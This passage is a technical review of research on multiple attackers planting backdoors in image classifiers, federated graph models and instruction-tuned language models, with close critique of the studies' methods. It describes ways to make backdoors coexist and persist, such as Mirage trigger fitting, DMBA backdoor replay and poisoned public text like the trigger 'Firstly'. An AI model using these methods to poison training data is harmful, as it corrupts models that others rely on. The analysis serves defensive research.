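The model may also have learned a simpler rule that associates any random coloured pixels with the target label. When all five attackers choose the label "4", half of the pool consists of images with such pixels and that label, so training does not require the model to distinguish one attacker's pattern from another's. A random pattern that nobody used in training would test this, but that control is missing. If such a pattern also worked, the attackers would have planted one broad backdoor without designing it, and a defender would face far more working triggers than there were attackers.

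The non-overlapping triggers were meant to test whether overlap matters, but they seem to have differed in size as well. Two patterns that each cover 55% of an image must share at least 10% of it, so the similarity of their shapes must be at least about 0.18. Two of the other four patterns have a reported similarity of zero to the first attacker's, so these triggers must have covered fewer pixels than the stated density. The model also classified 55% to 59% of images with such triggers correctly, compared with about 11% of images with random ones. A smaller trigger is harder to learn, so the low ASR in the last column does not show that attackers need overlapping patterns.

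Datta and Shadbolt tested backdoor adversarial training, in which the defender adds its own triggers during training. This defence reduced the attackers' advantage from agreeing on a label but did not remove it. At a density of 0.55, the average ASR was 27.4% when the attackers used one label and 15.4% when they used different labels. Datta and Shadbolt give 20.3% as the equilibrium between attackers and defender. This equals the average over the three label arrangements they tried, but attackers free to choose would pick the one that gives 27.4%.

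### Equal shares with random labels

A later defence paper, *Low-Loss Subspace Compression for Clean Gains against Multi-Agent Backdoor Attacks* (Datta and Shadbolt, 2022), reports results for a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with one, ten and a hundred attackers, who pick target labels at random. The results allow a comparison at equal shares per attacker, since a lone attacker with a poison rate of 0.1 poisons 9% of the pool, as does each of ten attackers with a rate of 1.0.

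| Density | One attacker, 9% of the pool | Ten attackers, 9% each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.5 | 12.6 |
| 0.2 | 22.5 | 13.5 |
| 0.4 | 65.4 | 16.9 |
| 0.8 | 94.0 | 24.5 |
| 1.0 | 100.0 | 10.0 |

Smaller shares cannot explain these gaps, so other attackers do seem to hurt an attacker when their labels differ. But ten attackers at this rate poison 90% of the pool, leaving only the defender's 10% clean. A fair test would keep the total low, for instance with ten attackers who each poison 1% of the pool.

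The last row is odd. The spread that Datta and Shadbolt report for the ten attackers, 0.316, is exactly what results if one attacker succeeds every time and the other nine never do. The model apparently gave every speckled image the same label. Yet at a density of 1.0 the trigger replaces the whole image, so each attacker's marked samples are all the same picture. A network that can classify CIFAR-10 should be able to memorise ten pictures. Either training stopped too early, or the patterns used in testing did not match those used in training. In both cases the model would recognise speckles but not tell one attacker's from another's, and an attacker would succeed only if the model happened to give every speckled image that attacker's label.

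### Ten triggers of different kinds

In a study first posted in 2024, Li and colleagues used ten kinds of trigger from earlier papers. Some alter a small part of the image, for example by changing a single pixel or adding a checkerboard. Others blend a pattern into the whole image, warp it slightly, or generate a different change for each image. In the parallel version, the model trains on all ten triggers at once, each applied to a separate set of images.

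The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10, averaged over the ten triggers and four networks. The columns differ in how the attackers relabel their images: all to one class, each to the class after its true one, or to random classes.

| Share of the data per trigger | One label | Next class | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.5 | 88.0 | 86.4 |
| 0.1% | 82.9 | 38.4 | 65.7 |
| 0.05% | 64.0 | 15.4 | 41.2 |
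| 0.02% | 33.3 | 3.0 | 23.3 |

The paper's formula draws a random label for every sample. No model could have predicted such labels 86.4% of the time, so the experiment probably drew one random label for each trigger and kept it fixed. In that case, the last column approximates the case of independent attackers with different targets.

Li and colleagues did not report how each trigger performs alone at these shares. At 1% with one label, this hardly matters, because the nine other triggers could have lowered the average attacker's ASR by at most 1.5 points. At 0.02%, low ASRs could come from interference or from too few samples. Li and colleagues blame weak triggers, since almost all fail under the next-class rule, but only testing each trigger alone could confirm this.

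Even when a large share of the data was poisoned, not every trigger worked alongside the others. On a 20-class subset of ImageNet, with 10% of the data poisoned and one target label, the Trojan trigger reached only 18.6% on a ResNet-50, while the other four triggers reached between 73.1% and 92.4%.

The order of attacks mattered more. In the sequential version, the attackers added their triggers one after another, each training for ten epochs (passes through the data). The single-pixel trigger fell from 91.9% to 41.0% after training on the checkerboard, then to 2.5% after Trojan. Later attackers could also help earlier ones by accident. Training on a trigger called Dynamic brought the checkerboard from 45% back to 100%. Li and colleagues suggest this happened because the two patterns have similar pixels. They present the sequential version as a model of repeated fine-tuning, where each attacker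 starts from a network someone else has already poisoned.

In the third version, one attacker or a colluding group blends four triggers into each marked image. The combined trigger reached an attack success rate of at least 90%. Its parts were much weaker alone, with two of them reaching 52.9% and 21.4% by the end of training. In the 2026 experiment with a fixed shared trigger, the whole pattern also worked far better than any piece.

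### Why the results differ

The size of each attacker's share can't fully explain the failures in the 2021 paper. Attackers who each marked 2.4% of the pool mostly failed there, while attackers who each marked 1% succeeded in Li and colleagues' experiments, despite having more rivals. Both studies used CIFAR-10 and included ResNet-18 among their networks. Even the single-pixel trigger had an average attack success rate of 75.2% when it marked 0.1% of the data. Random-pixel triggers might still need more examples than the other triggers, which only a test with a lone attacker marking 2.4% of the data could show.

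A more likely reason is that Datta and colleagues gave all attackers the same kind of trigger, while Li and colleagues gave each a different kind. A model can easily tell a warped image from one with a checkerboard in the corner and attach a separate label to each. In Li and colleagues' plots of a trained network's internal representations, the triggers formed separate clusters, except under the next-class rule. Telling ten sets of random speckles apart is harder, and if the network treats them as one feature, the attackers' different labels will conflict. This would explain why a common label helped so much in 2022. Running Li and colleagues' procedure with ten random-pixel triggers would test this explanation.

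Conflicting labels do not explain why attackers with a common label failed in the first experiment of 2021. The training itself may have been at fault there, because the model's clean accuracy fell from 96.1% to 68.1% on MNIST and from 92.6% to 74.5% on CIFAR-10 as the number of attackers rose from one to a hundred, although the total amount of poison stayed the same. In the 2022 follow-up, validation accuracy on MNIST was 99.7% with either one attacker or a hundred, and in the experiments of Li and colleagues, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 95% and 96%. There is therefore reasonable evidence of backfiring when attackers use similar triggers and different labels, but very little when their labels agree.

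### Two defences based on backfiring

Datta and colleagues proposed two defences for pools with several contributors. In the first, agent augmentation, the defender simulates attackers by adding randomly generated triggers to 60% of the data it supplies, while keeping the true labels. In the second, agent indexing, the defender trains a separate model for each contributor on everyone else's data, then uses that model whenever the contributor asks for a prediction.

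The table gives the average ASR, with clean accuracy in brackets. CutMix, the baseline, pastes parts of training images into one another.

| Defence | MNIST, one attacker | MNIST, five | CIFAR-10, one attacker | CIFAR-10, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 (96.1) | 15.5 (87.5) | 92.5 (92.6) | 22.3 (88.6) |
| CutMix | 55.6 (85.3) | 9.2 (80.4) | 45.8 (84.5) | 17.8 (82.0) |
| Agent augmentation | 2.0 (82.6) | 1.3 (79.4) | 7.4 (78.9) | 6.5 (78.5) |
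| Agent indexing | 2.4 (90.1) | 1.4 (91.2) | 4.5 (87.6) | 3.7 (89.4) |

Both defences nearly eliminated the backdoors, but neither result depends on attackers harming one another. Unlike real attackers, the defender gives the triggers correct labels, which directly teaches the model that random pixels don't matter. The method lowers clean accuracy by about 14 points against a lone attacker. It also relies on the defender being able to guess what the triggers look like. In these tests, attackers and defender used the same generator of random patterns. A defender who prepared for such patterns might gain little protection against other triggers, such as sunglasses or a warped image.

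Agent indexing works because the model that answers an attacker's queries was trained without that attacker's samples. The defender has to know who supplied each sample and who is asking for each prediction, make new identities hard to obtain, and train as many models as there are contributors. As Datta and colleagues acknowledge, the defence fails if two attackers share a trigger and a target label, because the model trained without one attacker's data is still trained on the other's. A shared trigger therefore has a clear advantage over independent ones against this defence. Attackers who never coordinated might sometimes get the same benefit by chance, if one's trigger activates another's backdoor, as happened with Trojan and Dynamic in the sequential tests of Li and colleagues.

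Relying on backfiring alone would be risky even where it occurs, because a failed backdoor can still cause errors. In the 2022 follow-up, with a hundred attackers on CIFAR-10, 12.1% of the images with triggers received the target label and 15.5% received the correct one, so at least 72% received some other wrong label.

Li and colleagues also tested existing defences, most of them designed for a single trigger. Neural Cleanse searches a finished model for a small pattern that makes the model give images from any class the same label. Neural Cleanse and three other detection methods had some success when all ten triggers led to one label, but struggled under the next-class and random-label rules, and none of the four reliably identified the target. Methods for removing backdoors, such as fine-tuning the model or pruning suspicious neurons, did not fully remove any of the ten triggers. Datta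 and Shadbolt warn that existing defences become less effective as the number of attackers grows, and found that some raised the attackers' average ASR.

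## Independent attackers with different targets in federated learning

When training data is pooled, attackers who use similar triggers but different target labels seem to weaken one another's attacks. Studies disagree about whether this also happens in federated learning. *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* concludes that independent attackers can each plant a backdoor without harming the model's ordinary accuracy. *Infighting in the Dark* and *Act in Collusion* report that one backdoor tends to survive while the others fail. The attackers' participation schedules differed greatly between studies, which probably explains much of the disagreement. The remaining disagreement shrinks when results are examined for each attacker instead of averaged.

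### Three tests of competing backdoors

The non-cooperative study uses up to eight attackers, each with its own target label. Their triggers are 24-pixel rectangles that all start in the top left corner and range from a single horizontal row to a single vertical column. In the main test, the attackers take part in each of 200 rounds and do not scale their updates. The server averages ten clients per round, so with eight attackers only two clients are benign.

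In *Infighting in the Dark*, three attackers blend faint patterns into the whole image. The attack lasts 100 rounds. In each round the server randomly selects ten of the 100 clients, and attackers can act only when they are among them. Each attacker therefore sends about ten updates, compared with 200 in the non-cooperative study.

In *Act in Collusion*, one adversary controls the three attacking clients, so they are not independent. The clients act in different rounds and scale their updates. In a preliminary test on traffic signs, with simple white blocks as triggers, an earlier backdoor often weakened sharply when a new one took effect. The main experiments use more elaborate triggers.

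| | *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks* | *Infighting in the Dark* | *Act in Collusion* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Eight, separate | Three, separate | Three clients of one adversary |
| Triggers | Small rectangles in one corner | Faint patterns over the whole image | A different colour channel and frequency band for each client |
| Participation | Every round | Random | In turn, with scaled updates |
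| Average ASR on CIFAR-10 without a remedy | 76.8% | 31.9% | 37.0% |
| Average ASR with the study's remedy | None proposed | 99.5% | 96.9% |

An average ASR near one third suggests that one of three attackers wins and the other two lose. *Infighting in the Dark* reports figures that confirm this for ordinary poisoning. On CIFAR-10, the best attacker exceeded 90% and was 87.7 points ahead of the worst. The average was 31.9%, so the other two must have had an ASR of only 2% to 3%. The averages on CIFAR-100 and GTSRB were 32.6% and 33.3%, with even larger gaps between the best and worst attackers.

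The winning attacker's score shows that about ten updates can be enough to plant a backdoor under these conditions, although the losing attackers may have had fewer by chance. The conflict also appeared when each of the three attackers used a different training method, so it does not depend on them all using the same one.

### Eight attackers, seen one at a time

The non-cooperative study also tested each trigger with a lone attacker, which allows an estimate of the effect of seven rivals. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) under continuous participation.

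| Dataset | Lone attacker, average over the eight triggers | Eight attackers together, average | Weakest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.4 | 84.8 | 41.3 |
| MNIST | 97.2 | 84.8 | 49.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.9 | 76.8 | 27.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 94.3 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

In this comparison, every attacker sends one update per round with a weight of one tenth, whether or not there are other attackers. In the pooled experiments of 2021, each attacker's contribution shrank as others joined. The additional attackers here replace benign clients, who would have weakened the backdoor, so the losses in the table may understate the conflict between attackers.

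The attacker with the vertical strip was the weakest on each of the first three datasets. *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* suggests that the strip's shape makes it hard to recognise. But on Fashion-MNIST, the eight attackers averaged an ASR of 99.4% when each attacked alone, which is possible only if every one of them reached at least 95%. The model therefore learned the strip easily when it was the only trigger, and competing attackers cut its ASR by more than half.

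On Tiny ImageNet, the conflict grew with the number of attackers. Two attackers reached success rates of 89.3% and 86.3%. With three, the rates were 89.9%, 4.5% and 1.9%, similar to the one winner and two losers in *Infighting in the Dark*. With eight, none reached 0.1%. The non-cooperative study suggests that the model may be unable to learn the ordinary task and several backdoors together because it is too small or there are too many classes.

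On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate (ASR) rose from 61.3% with one attacker to 80.0% with seven because the attackers who joined later had more effective triggers. The study interprets this rise as growing vulnerability, although the first attacker's own ASR fell from 61.3% to 46.6%. The first attacker's result is also uncertain, since all eight triggers scored at least 74.1% with a lone attacker in the study's separate test. This difference of at least 12 points for the same trigger is larger than the average effect of seven rivals on this dataset.

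### Why the schedule matters

In another experiment from the same study, the eight attackers injected their backdoors ten rounds apart, each with a single scaled update. Every trigger reached nearly 100% ASR in its own round and fell to almost zero by the next injection. Thirty rounds after the last injection, the average ASR was 27.8% on Fashion-MNIST, 3.4% on MNIST and 0.9% on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, the last attacker's ASR was still 99.3%, but the model's clean accuracy was 0.5%. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so a model that gives every image the same label would also score 0.5%, and the high ASR probably reflects a broken model rather than a working backdoor.

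With the same set of triggers, most backdoors coexisted on three datasets when all the attackers were always present, but failed when the attackers took turns. Competition cannot be the only cause, because the first attacker's ASR collapsed before any rival acted, and benign training must account for that drop. Still, these results agree with *Act in Collusion* much better than the paper's general conclusion does.

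Continuous participation helps because each attacker renews its backdoor in every round, so none has the advantage of acting last. It also leaves benign training little chance to erode the backdoors, since eight of the ten clients are attackers. In *Infighting in the Dark*, by contrast, an average round contains 0.3 attackers and 9.7 benign clients.

The triggers may also contribute to the difference. Faint patterns that cover the whole image might activate more features in common than small rectangles do, although the rectangles also overlap: the 4-by-6-pixel rectangle shares 16 of its 24 pixels with the 6-by-4 one. No study has tested both kinds of trigger under both schedules, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the triggers and how much from the schedules.

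### How two targets collide

*Infighting in the Dark* traces the conflict to how a network represents triggered images. An ordinary backdoor produces unusual internal features that lie away from every real class, including the target, and the model learns to attach the target label to that region. If several attackers' triggers lead to the same region, the model has no basis for giving them different labels. Attackers who use Neurotoxin to make their backdoors last can run into the same problem, because it may lead all of them to the same rarely changed weights. Three attackers using it averaged 53.0% on CIFAR-10 and 32.6% on CIFAR-100.

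The linear example from the first section, with ten clients weighted one tenth each, can show the collision step by step. Attacker A wants label a, and attacker B wants label b. A's trigger activates a combination of features represented by the unit vector u, and B's activates one represented by the unit vector v. The cosine similarity c between u and v is 1 if the triggers activate identical features and 0 if they activate unrelated ones.

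A adds u to the weights of label a, and B adds v to the weights of label b. Averaging reduces these changes to 0.1u and 0.1v. An image with A's trigger then raises the two scores by

label a: 0.1 × (u · u) = 0.1

label b: 0.1 × (v · u) = 0.1c

so label a leads label b by 0.1(1 − c). The same calculation applies to B's trigger with the labels exchanged.

| Similarity of features, c | Gain for the attacker's own label | Gain for the rival's label | Lead over the rival's label |
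|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

If the features are unrelated, neither attacker affects the other, and both backdoors work if a gain of 0.1 is enough to overcome the true class. If the features are identical, the two target labels tie on every triggered image.

A small advantage for one label breaks such a tie for both triggers. Suppose that benign training removes a tenth of the added weight per round and that A acted one round before B. Label a then has a gain of 0.09 and label b has a gain of 0.1, so the model classifies images with either trigger as b, and B's ASR is high while A's is zero. If A takes part again before B does, the result reverses. This would explain why the leading attacker in *Infighting in the Dark* can change during training.

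In real training, the attackers can interfere with each other more than this sum implies. When A trains on a model that already assigns label b to the features of A's trigger, lowering the score of b reduces A's loss, as does raising the score of a. A therefore removes part of B's backdoor while building its own.

Similarity between the triggers' features makes attackers with different targets work against each other, but it helps them if both want label a. Either trigger then raises that label's score by 0.1(1 + c), which ranges from 0.1 for unrelated features to 0.2 for identical ones.

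### Mirage: separate backdoors without contact

*Infighting in the Dark* proposes an attack called Mirage, in which each attacker makes its trigger resemble its own target class. The classes already occupy different regions of the network's feature space, so triggers with different targets are kept apart without the attackers having to know about one another.

Each attacker takes the part of the current global model that turns images into features and trains a small detector on top of it to distinguish clean images of the target class from images with the trigger. The attacker then adjusts the trigger until the detector confuses the two. A further step moves the triggered images away from their original features and towards the target label. This is meant to place them well inside the target class, where small changes to the model are less likely to push them out.

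With three attackers and no defence, Mirage averaged 99.5% on CIFAR-10, 99.1% on CIFAR-100 and 99.7% on GTSRB, up from about a third with ordinary poisoning. Adding attackers made little difference. On CIFAR-10, a lone attacker reached 99.1% and five averaged 98.5%. Across the three datasets, no attacker in any group of up to five fell below 97.3%. The method also worked when all three attackers put a 5×5-pixel patch in the same corner, with averages between 94.6% and 96.1%, so triggers can share a position and still lead to different labels.

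A3FL, the adaptive attack from 2023, did almost as well as Mirage, averaging between 98.7% and 99.6% on the same three datasets, at most 0.4 points behind. While fitting its trigger, an A3FL attacker simulates a model that is being trained to forget the backdoor. *Infighting in the Dark* argues that this happens to imitate the effect of rivals, and that the attacker therefore finds a trigger that survives them. Mirage and A3FL both kept an ASR above 90% through 900 further rounds without poisoning, while the ASRs of the other methods fell quickly. Mirage has a clearer advantage when the server uses a defence.

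Mirage attackers both avoid one another's features and fit their triggers to the model, so the large gain over ordinary poisoning doesn't separate the effects of these two changes. A fitted trigger might have been stronger even without other attackers. Testing a lone attacker that uses ordinary poisoning on the same schedule would show how much of the original failure came from competition. As with CerP, the study reports no ASR for the fitted triggers on a clean model.

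### One adversary, three kinds of trigger

In DMBA, the attack in *Act in Collusion*, the adversary coordinates the clients to keep their backdoors separate. It gives one client the red channel of the image, another the green and the third the blue. Each client also changes a different band of spatial frequencies, which describe how quickly brightness varies across an image.

When three clients used different triggers and each trained only on its own, one backdoor survived and the other two almost disappeared. Backdoor replay addresses this by having every client also train on a few images with the other clients' triggers. Each poisoned batch of 64 images contains eight with the client's own trigger and three with each of the other two. In the control, all 14 poisoned images carry the client's own trigger. The table gives the attack success rate of each backdoor.

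| Dataset | Own trigger only | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.3, 100.0, 3.6 | 96.9, 94.5, 99.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0, 100.0, 0 | 91.2, 95.8, 92.3 |
| GTSRB | 0, 100.0, 0 | 98.7, 99.8, 99.3 |

The comparison is well matched because the clients, triggers and labels stay the same, and each trigger still appears on 14 images per batch in total across the three clients (8 + 3 + 3). Only the distribution of those images among the clients changes, and the average ASR rises by about 60 points or more on each dataset.

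The explanation in *Act in Collusion* is less convincing. The paper says that the clients' updates conflict when the server aggregates them, and it reports cosine similarities of −0.04, −0.11 and −0.17 between their last-layer gradients. These values correspond to angles between 92 and 100 degrees, so the gradients are nearly perpendicular; directly opposed gradients would have a similarity of −1. The clients also act in different rounds, so the server does not average their malicious updates together.

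Forgetting seems a more likely cause. A scaled update largely replaces the shared model with one client's version, and training only on that client's trigger does nothing to preserve the other backdoors. With replay, every client's version contains all three backdoors. The paper reports that only the most recent backdoor survived without replay, which fits this explanation. However, the surviving backdoor in its table is always the second client's, so the explanation holds only if that client acted last.

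DMBA's elaborate trigger design does not seem essential either. The researchers compared it with simpler triggers in what they describe as the same attack framework, apparently with replay throughout. Plain triangles in different positions did better on two of the three datasets, averaging 99.5% on CIFAR-100 and 94.7% on GTSRB, compared with 87.8% and 93.8% for DMBA's triggers. On CIFAR-10, the triangles averaged 94.8% and DMBA's triggers 95.9%. The main advantage of DMBA's triggers is that they are harder for people to see.

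The triggers must still differ somewhat, because replay can preserve only associations that a model can learn together. When the researchers made the triggers overlap, the three ASRs on CIFAR-10 were 95.4%, 0% and 0%. If the triggers were identical, no amount of training could have avoided this. The model can give an image only one label, so the average ASR could hardly exceed one third.

DMBA stayed close to or above 90% with up to nine malicious clients, fell to about 80% with 12 and 15, and collapsed with 18. *Act in Collusion* suggests that the model runs out of capacity, but its replay formula offers a simpler explanation. If the settings stayed the same, a poisoned batch with N clients would contain 8 + 3(N − 1) triggered images. With 18 clients, 59 of the 64 images would be triggered and only five would be clean. The lack of clean examples would then explain the collapse in clean accuracy,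 whatever the model's capacity.

### Agreeing to differ

In most of the attacks described earlier, the attackers worked together towards one pattern and one label. DMBA's clients instead coordinate by choosing different patterns and labels. They also share examples of every trigger so that no client's training erases another's backdoor. A defender who looks only for a common trigger would miss this kind of collusion.

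Mirage achieves a similar separation without any agreement between attackers, because each can use the global model to locate its target class. Mirage and DMBA both achieve results close to the maximum, and their schedules differ, so the results don't show whether coordination adds anything once attackers fit their triggers this way. A comparison under random participation would help, with one group using Mirage independently and another using Mirage while also sharing images that contain their triggers.

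*Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* combines close coordination with triggers that resemble their target classes. In its main test, 30 of 100 clients collude. Each of the 30 trains a faint trigger for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, using correctly labeled images of that class. A coordinator averages the clients' triggers for each class, and all 30 clients then train with the averaged triggers. Because they use the same trigger for the same class, the clients do not compete.

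The ten triggers had an average ASR of 88.8%, with individual scores from 79.1% to 95.3%. But the same patterns reached 77.4% on an unpoisoned model, a baseline missing from the Mirage results. Poisoning therefore added only 11.4 points, and most of the effect came from patterns that a clean model already mistakes for the target class.

### Changing only the number of targets

None of these studies cleanly compares one common target with several while keeping the attackers and their triggers fixed. The non-cooperative attackers always have different targets, as do the three attackers in the main tests of *Infighting in the Dark*. That paper says existing attacks work less well with different targets than with a common one, but its main results table has no matching group with a single target label. The feature-aggregation attack makes triggers for all ten classes together. Lian and colleagues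 classify DMBA and the feature-aggregation attack as attacks that distribute targets. They also list interference as one of four ways coordinated attacks can fail, but their own matched experiment uses a single target.

*Act in Collusion* reports the closest test. With three clients on CIFAR-10, the average ASR was 95.9% when all the target labels differed and 95.6% when some overlapped. This suggests that the number of targets hardly matters for DMBA, but the evidence is limited because replay was already protecting the backdoors, the ASR had little room to rise, and the labels overlapped only partly. A more informative test would leave out replay and compare three different labels with a single shared one.

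Such an experiment should also vary how similar the triggers are, because the linear example predicts opposite effects. For two attackers, the predictions are:

| | Unrelated features | Nearly identical features |
|---|---|---|
| One target | A gain of 0.1 for the target | A gain of almost 0.2 for the target |
| Two targets | A lead of 0.1 over the rival's label | A lead of almost 0 over the rival's label |

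The clients, samples and participation would stay the same in all four groups, and the experimenters would rotate the labels so that an easy target class did not favour one trigger. They could measure similarity inside a clean model before the attack.

They should also count how often an attacker's trigger produces a rival's target label. In the broken tie described above, A's ASR is zero even though every image with A's trigger gets the wrong label.

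## Split triggers in graph and language models

Almost all the experiments described so far used images, where the effect of splitting a trigger depended on whether the pieces lay close together or in the corners. These findings may not hold for graphs, which have no corners, or for text, where words have only an order. Researchers have tested split triggers on graphs, but with unequal numbers of attackers. In language models, the clearest evidence concerns one trigger that reaches many clients.

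### How attackers divide a graph trigger

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In a molecule, for example, the atoms are nodes and the bonds are edges. A typical task is to predict a property of the whole molecule. A graph neural network gives each node a list of numbers and repeatedly updates each list using the lists of neighbouring nodes. It then combines all the lists into one description of the graph and classifies that.

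A graph trigger is a small subgraph that the attacker inserts into the graph to be classified. Its size is the number of nodes, and its density is the share of possible edges that are present. Four nodes allow at most six edges, so a four-node trigger with three edges has a density of 0.5.

To split the trigger, each attacker takes its own small subgraph, called a local trigger. The global trigger is the union of the local ones, so two separate four-node triggers make a global trigger of eight nodes. Each local trigger could also serve as a complete trigger.

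### Two or three attackers against one

In *More is Better (Mostly)*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared two attacks on federated graph classification, mainly with five clients. In the distributed attack, two or three malicious clients each inserted a local trigger. In the centralised attack, a single malicious client inserted the global trigger. The distributed attack almost always had the higher ASR. The paper reports most of the ASRs only in charts.

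The comparison has the same weakness as the 2020 image experiments. If all five clients take part with equal weight, one attacker contributes 20% of the average, two contribute 40%, and three contribute 60%. The number of benign clients whose updates could weaken the backdoor falls from four to three or two. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the distributed attack also had more poisoned data. The higher ASR could therefore come entirely from the extra attackers. Testing this would require giving each of the two or three attackers the global trigger.

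Xu and colleagues tried giving the attackers one shared local trigger. They report that this was not stronger but give no figures. The test is relevant to whether attackers gain by agreeing on a pattern, although it used a local trigger rather than the complete global one.

The journal version, *Unveiling the Threat* (Xu, Koffas and Picek, 2024), covers the same two attacks. According to its abstract, neither of the two defences tested could remove the backdoors without harming the original task. In a footnote to a revised version, Xu and colleagues withdraw their 2022 result for FLAME, a defence that filters out unusual updates, limits the size of the rest and adds noise.

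### When a local trigger works as well as the global one

In the centralised attack, the malicious client trained only on the global trigger, yet each local trigger had about the same ASR as the global one. By contrast, when attackers used a complete trigger against image models in the 2026 experiment, the best single piece typically had only about a fifth of the full trigger's ASR.

A possible explanation is that the graph model learned a broader rule than the attacker intended. A graph network combines information from all nodes regardless of their position. If the trigger is much denser than the rest of the graph, the model could learn to associate any dense cluster with the target label, and a smaller cluster might then be enough to activate the backdoor. ASRs close to the maximum could also hide a real difference between the local and global triggers.

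Researchers could test the first explanation by inserting a random subgraph that no attacker had used in training, with the same size and density as the attackers' triggers. If it also produced the target label, attackers could be strengthening the same backdoor with different subgraphs without ever communicating. Agreeing on a pattern would then add little, which would fit the result for the shared local trigger. Attackers with different target labels would compete, as in the image experiments.

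According to *Bkd-FedGNN*, a benchmark for backdoors in federated graph networks, earlier research covered too few settings. Trigger density deserves particular attention in future tests because it may determine whether separately chosen triggers behave like a shared one.

### A different trigger for each graph

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses*, replaced fixed subgraphs with triggers fitted to each graph. Their attack, Opt-GDBA, trains a generator that chooses where to put the trigger in a graph and how to connect the trigger's nodes. The attack reached an ASR above 90% on almost all of the six datasets. According to Lian and colleagues, 20% of the clients in the main set-up were malicious and the server selected half of all clients in each round.

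Yang and colleagues included a baseline in which all the attackers used the same random trigger, a comparison that many studies of split triggers leave out. However, they equalised the total number of trigger edges by adjusting the share of attackers, so the number of attackers may have differed between groups. As with pixel matching in the image experiments, equal totals don't ensure equal numbers of malicious updates.

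With fitted triggers, two attackers could use the same generator and still insert different subgraphs, because the generator adapts to each graph. They would then be coordinating on a method rather than a pattern. Opt-GDBA therefore needs the same two controls as fitted image triggers: attackers who each train a generator alone, and a test of the subgraphs on a clean model.

Lian and colleagues list no persistence measurements for Opt-GDBA or the earlier graph attacks, so it is unknown whether a split graph trigger outlasts a shared one.

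### A guarantee that covers any small trigger

Yang and colleagues also developed a certified defence, which comes with a mathematical guarantee. It divides a test graph into many subgraphs, has the model classify each one, and chooses the label with the most votes. Dividing the graph limits how many subgraphs a small trigger can affect.

Suppose the winning label has Vₐ votes, the runner-up has V_b, and a trigger can affect at most m subgraphs. In the worst case, every affected subgraph switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up. The winner then has Vₐ − m votes and the runner-up V_b + m, so the prediction cannot change if

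2m < Vₐ − V_b

With 60 subgraphs and a vote of 52 to 8, changing 20 votes would leave a result of 32 to 28, so the prediction would stand. With a vote of 45 to 15, changing 20 votes would reverse the result. The guaranteed limit therefore varies from graph to graph.

Certified accuracy is the share of test graphs that the vote classifies correctly with a large enough lead for the guarantee to hold. For arbitrary triggers of size 20, Yang and colleagues report certified accuracy close to ordinary accuracy in some cases and moderately lower in others. They also report zero certified backdoor accuracy on graphs altered by their own attack.

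The guarantee applies to any trigger shape and location, even if the model already contains a backdoor. It holds whether attackers shared the trigger, split it or worked independently, as long as everything inserted into the test graph stays within the limit. A defender must therefore count the size of the assembled global trigger, not just one local part. The guarantee only ensures that the trigger cannot change the vote, so if the model misclassifies the clean graph, the defence can preserve the wrong answer.

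### Pieces spread over time

Attackers can also divide a trigger by time. Lian and colleagues describe Time Bandits, an attack on event streams that places pieces of the trigger in different time slices of an input. They classify it as an attack without coordination between the malicious clients, so a split trigger does not always require attackers to exchange information during training.

Lian and colleagues report that the backdoor can still disappear if the server selects the attackers only early in training. Their result resembles the fading of image backdoors under benign updates, but it does not show whether a complete trigger would have lasted longer on the same schedule.

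### Poisoned text without malicious clients

For language models, the usual setting is federated instruction tuning, in which clients further train an existing language model on examples of instructions and good answers. To save memory and communication, they often freeze the original weights and train only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The server combines the clients' adapters after each round.

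Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, studied a case in which every client is honest. An adversary publishes poisoned text or contributes it to a crowdsourced dataset, and clients unknowingly train on it. These "affected clients" all push the model towards the adversary's answer without coordinating, because they train on poisoned text from the same adversary.

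Ten clients trained Vicuna-7B or Llama-2-7B on one of two question-answering datasets for 100 rounds. One version of the attack added the word "Firstly" to questions, and the other used the rare strings "cf", "mn", "bb" and "tq". The table gives the ASR when poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data and were spread throughout it.

| Dataset | Model | "Firstly" | Rare strings |
|---|---|---|---|
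| TriviaQA | Vicuna | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 2 | 99.5 | 98.2 |
| SimpleQuestions | Vicuna | 98.5 | 98.1 |
| SimpleQuestions | Llama 2 | 95.2 | 92.8 |

The ordinary word "Firstly" worked about as well as the strings, but trivia questions seldom contain it, so it may have been almost as distinctive as "tq" in these datasets. A word that often appears with correct answers in benign clients' data would be a harder test, because training on that data would keep weakening the word's link to the adversary's answer.

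Zhao and colleagues also show a conversation in which a user tells ChatGPT to add a malicious link whenever a question contains a word like "Firstly", and ChatGPT then does so. Poisoned examples could enter a collection of user conversations this way. The conversation is not evidence of a backdoor in ChatGPT, because the instruction was still in the conversation.

### How the poison is spread

Zhao and colleagues also varied the amount of poisoned data and the number of affected clients. The table combines their reported results. The total share is calculated by assuming that the ten clients held equal amounts of data and that the stated poison ratio applies to each affected client.

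| Affected clients | Poisoned share of each one's data | Poisoned share of all data | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | Below 1% |
| 4 | 10% | 4% | Above 60% |
| 10 | 2% | 2% | Above 70% |
| 10 | 6% | 6% | About 95% |

Going from one affected client to four also quadruples the amount of poison, so comparing the first two rows does not separate the effect of more clients from the effect of more poison. The third row is more informative because ten clients with 2% each produced a strong backdoor with half as much poison as four clients with 10% each.

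This suggests that how the poison is spread across clients matters as well as the total. Once an affected client's adapter has learned the trigger, extra poisoned examples may change its update very little, while another affected client adds another poisoned update and leaves one fewer clean client to counteract it. In the image experiments, too, extra attackers helped largely by adding malicious updates. A direct test would keep the total at 4% and compare four clients with 10% of their examples poisoned to ten clients with 4% poisoned.

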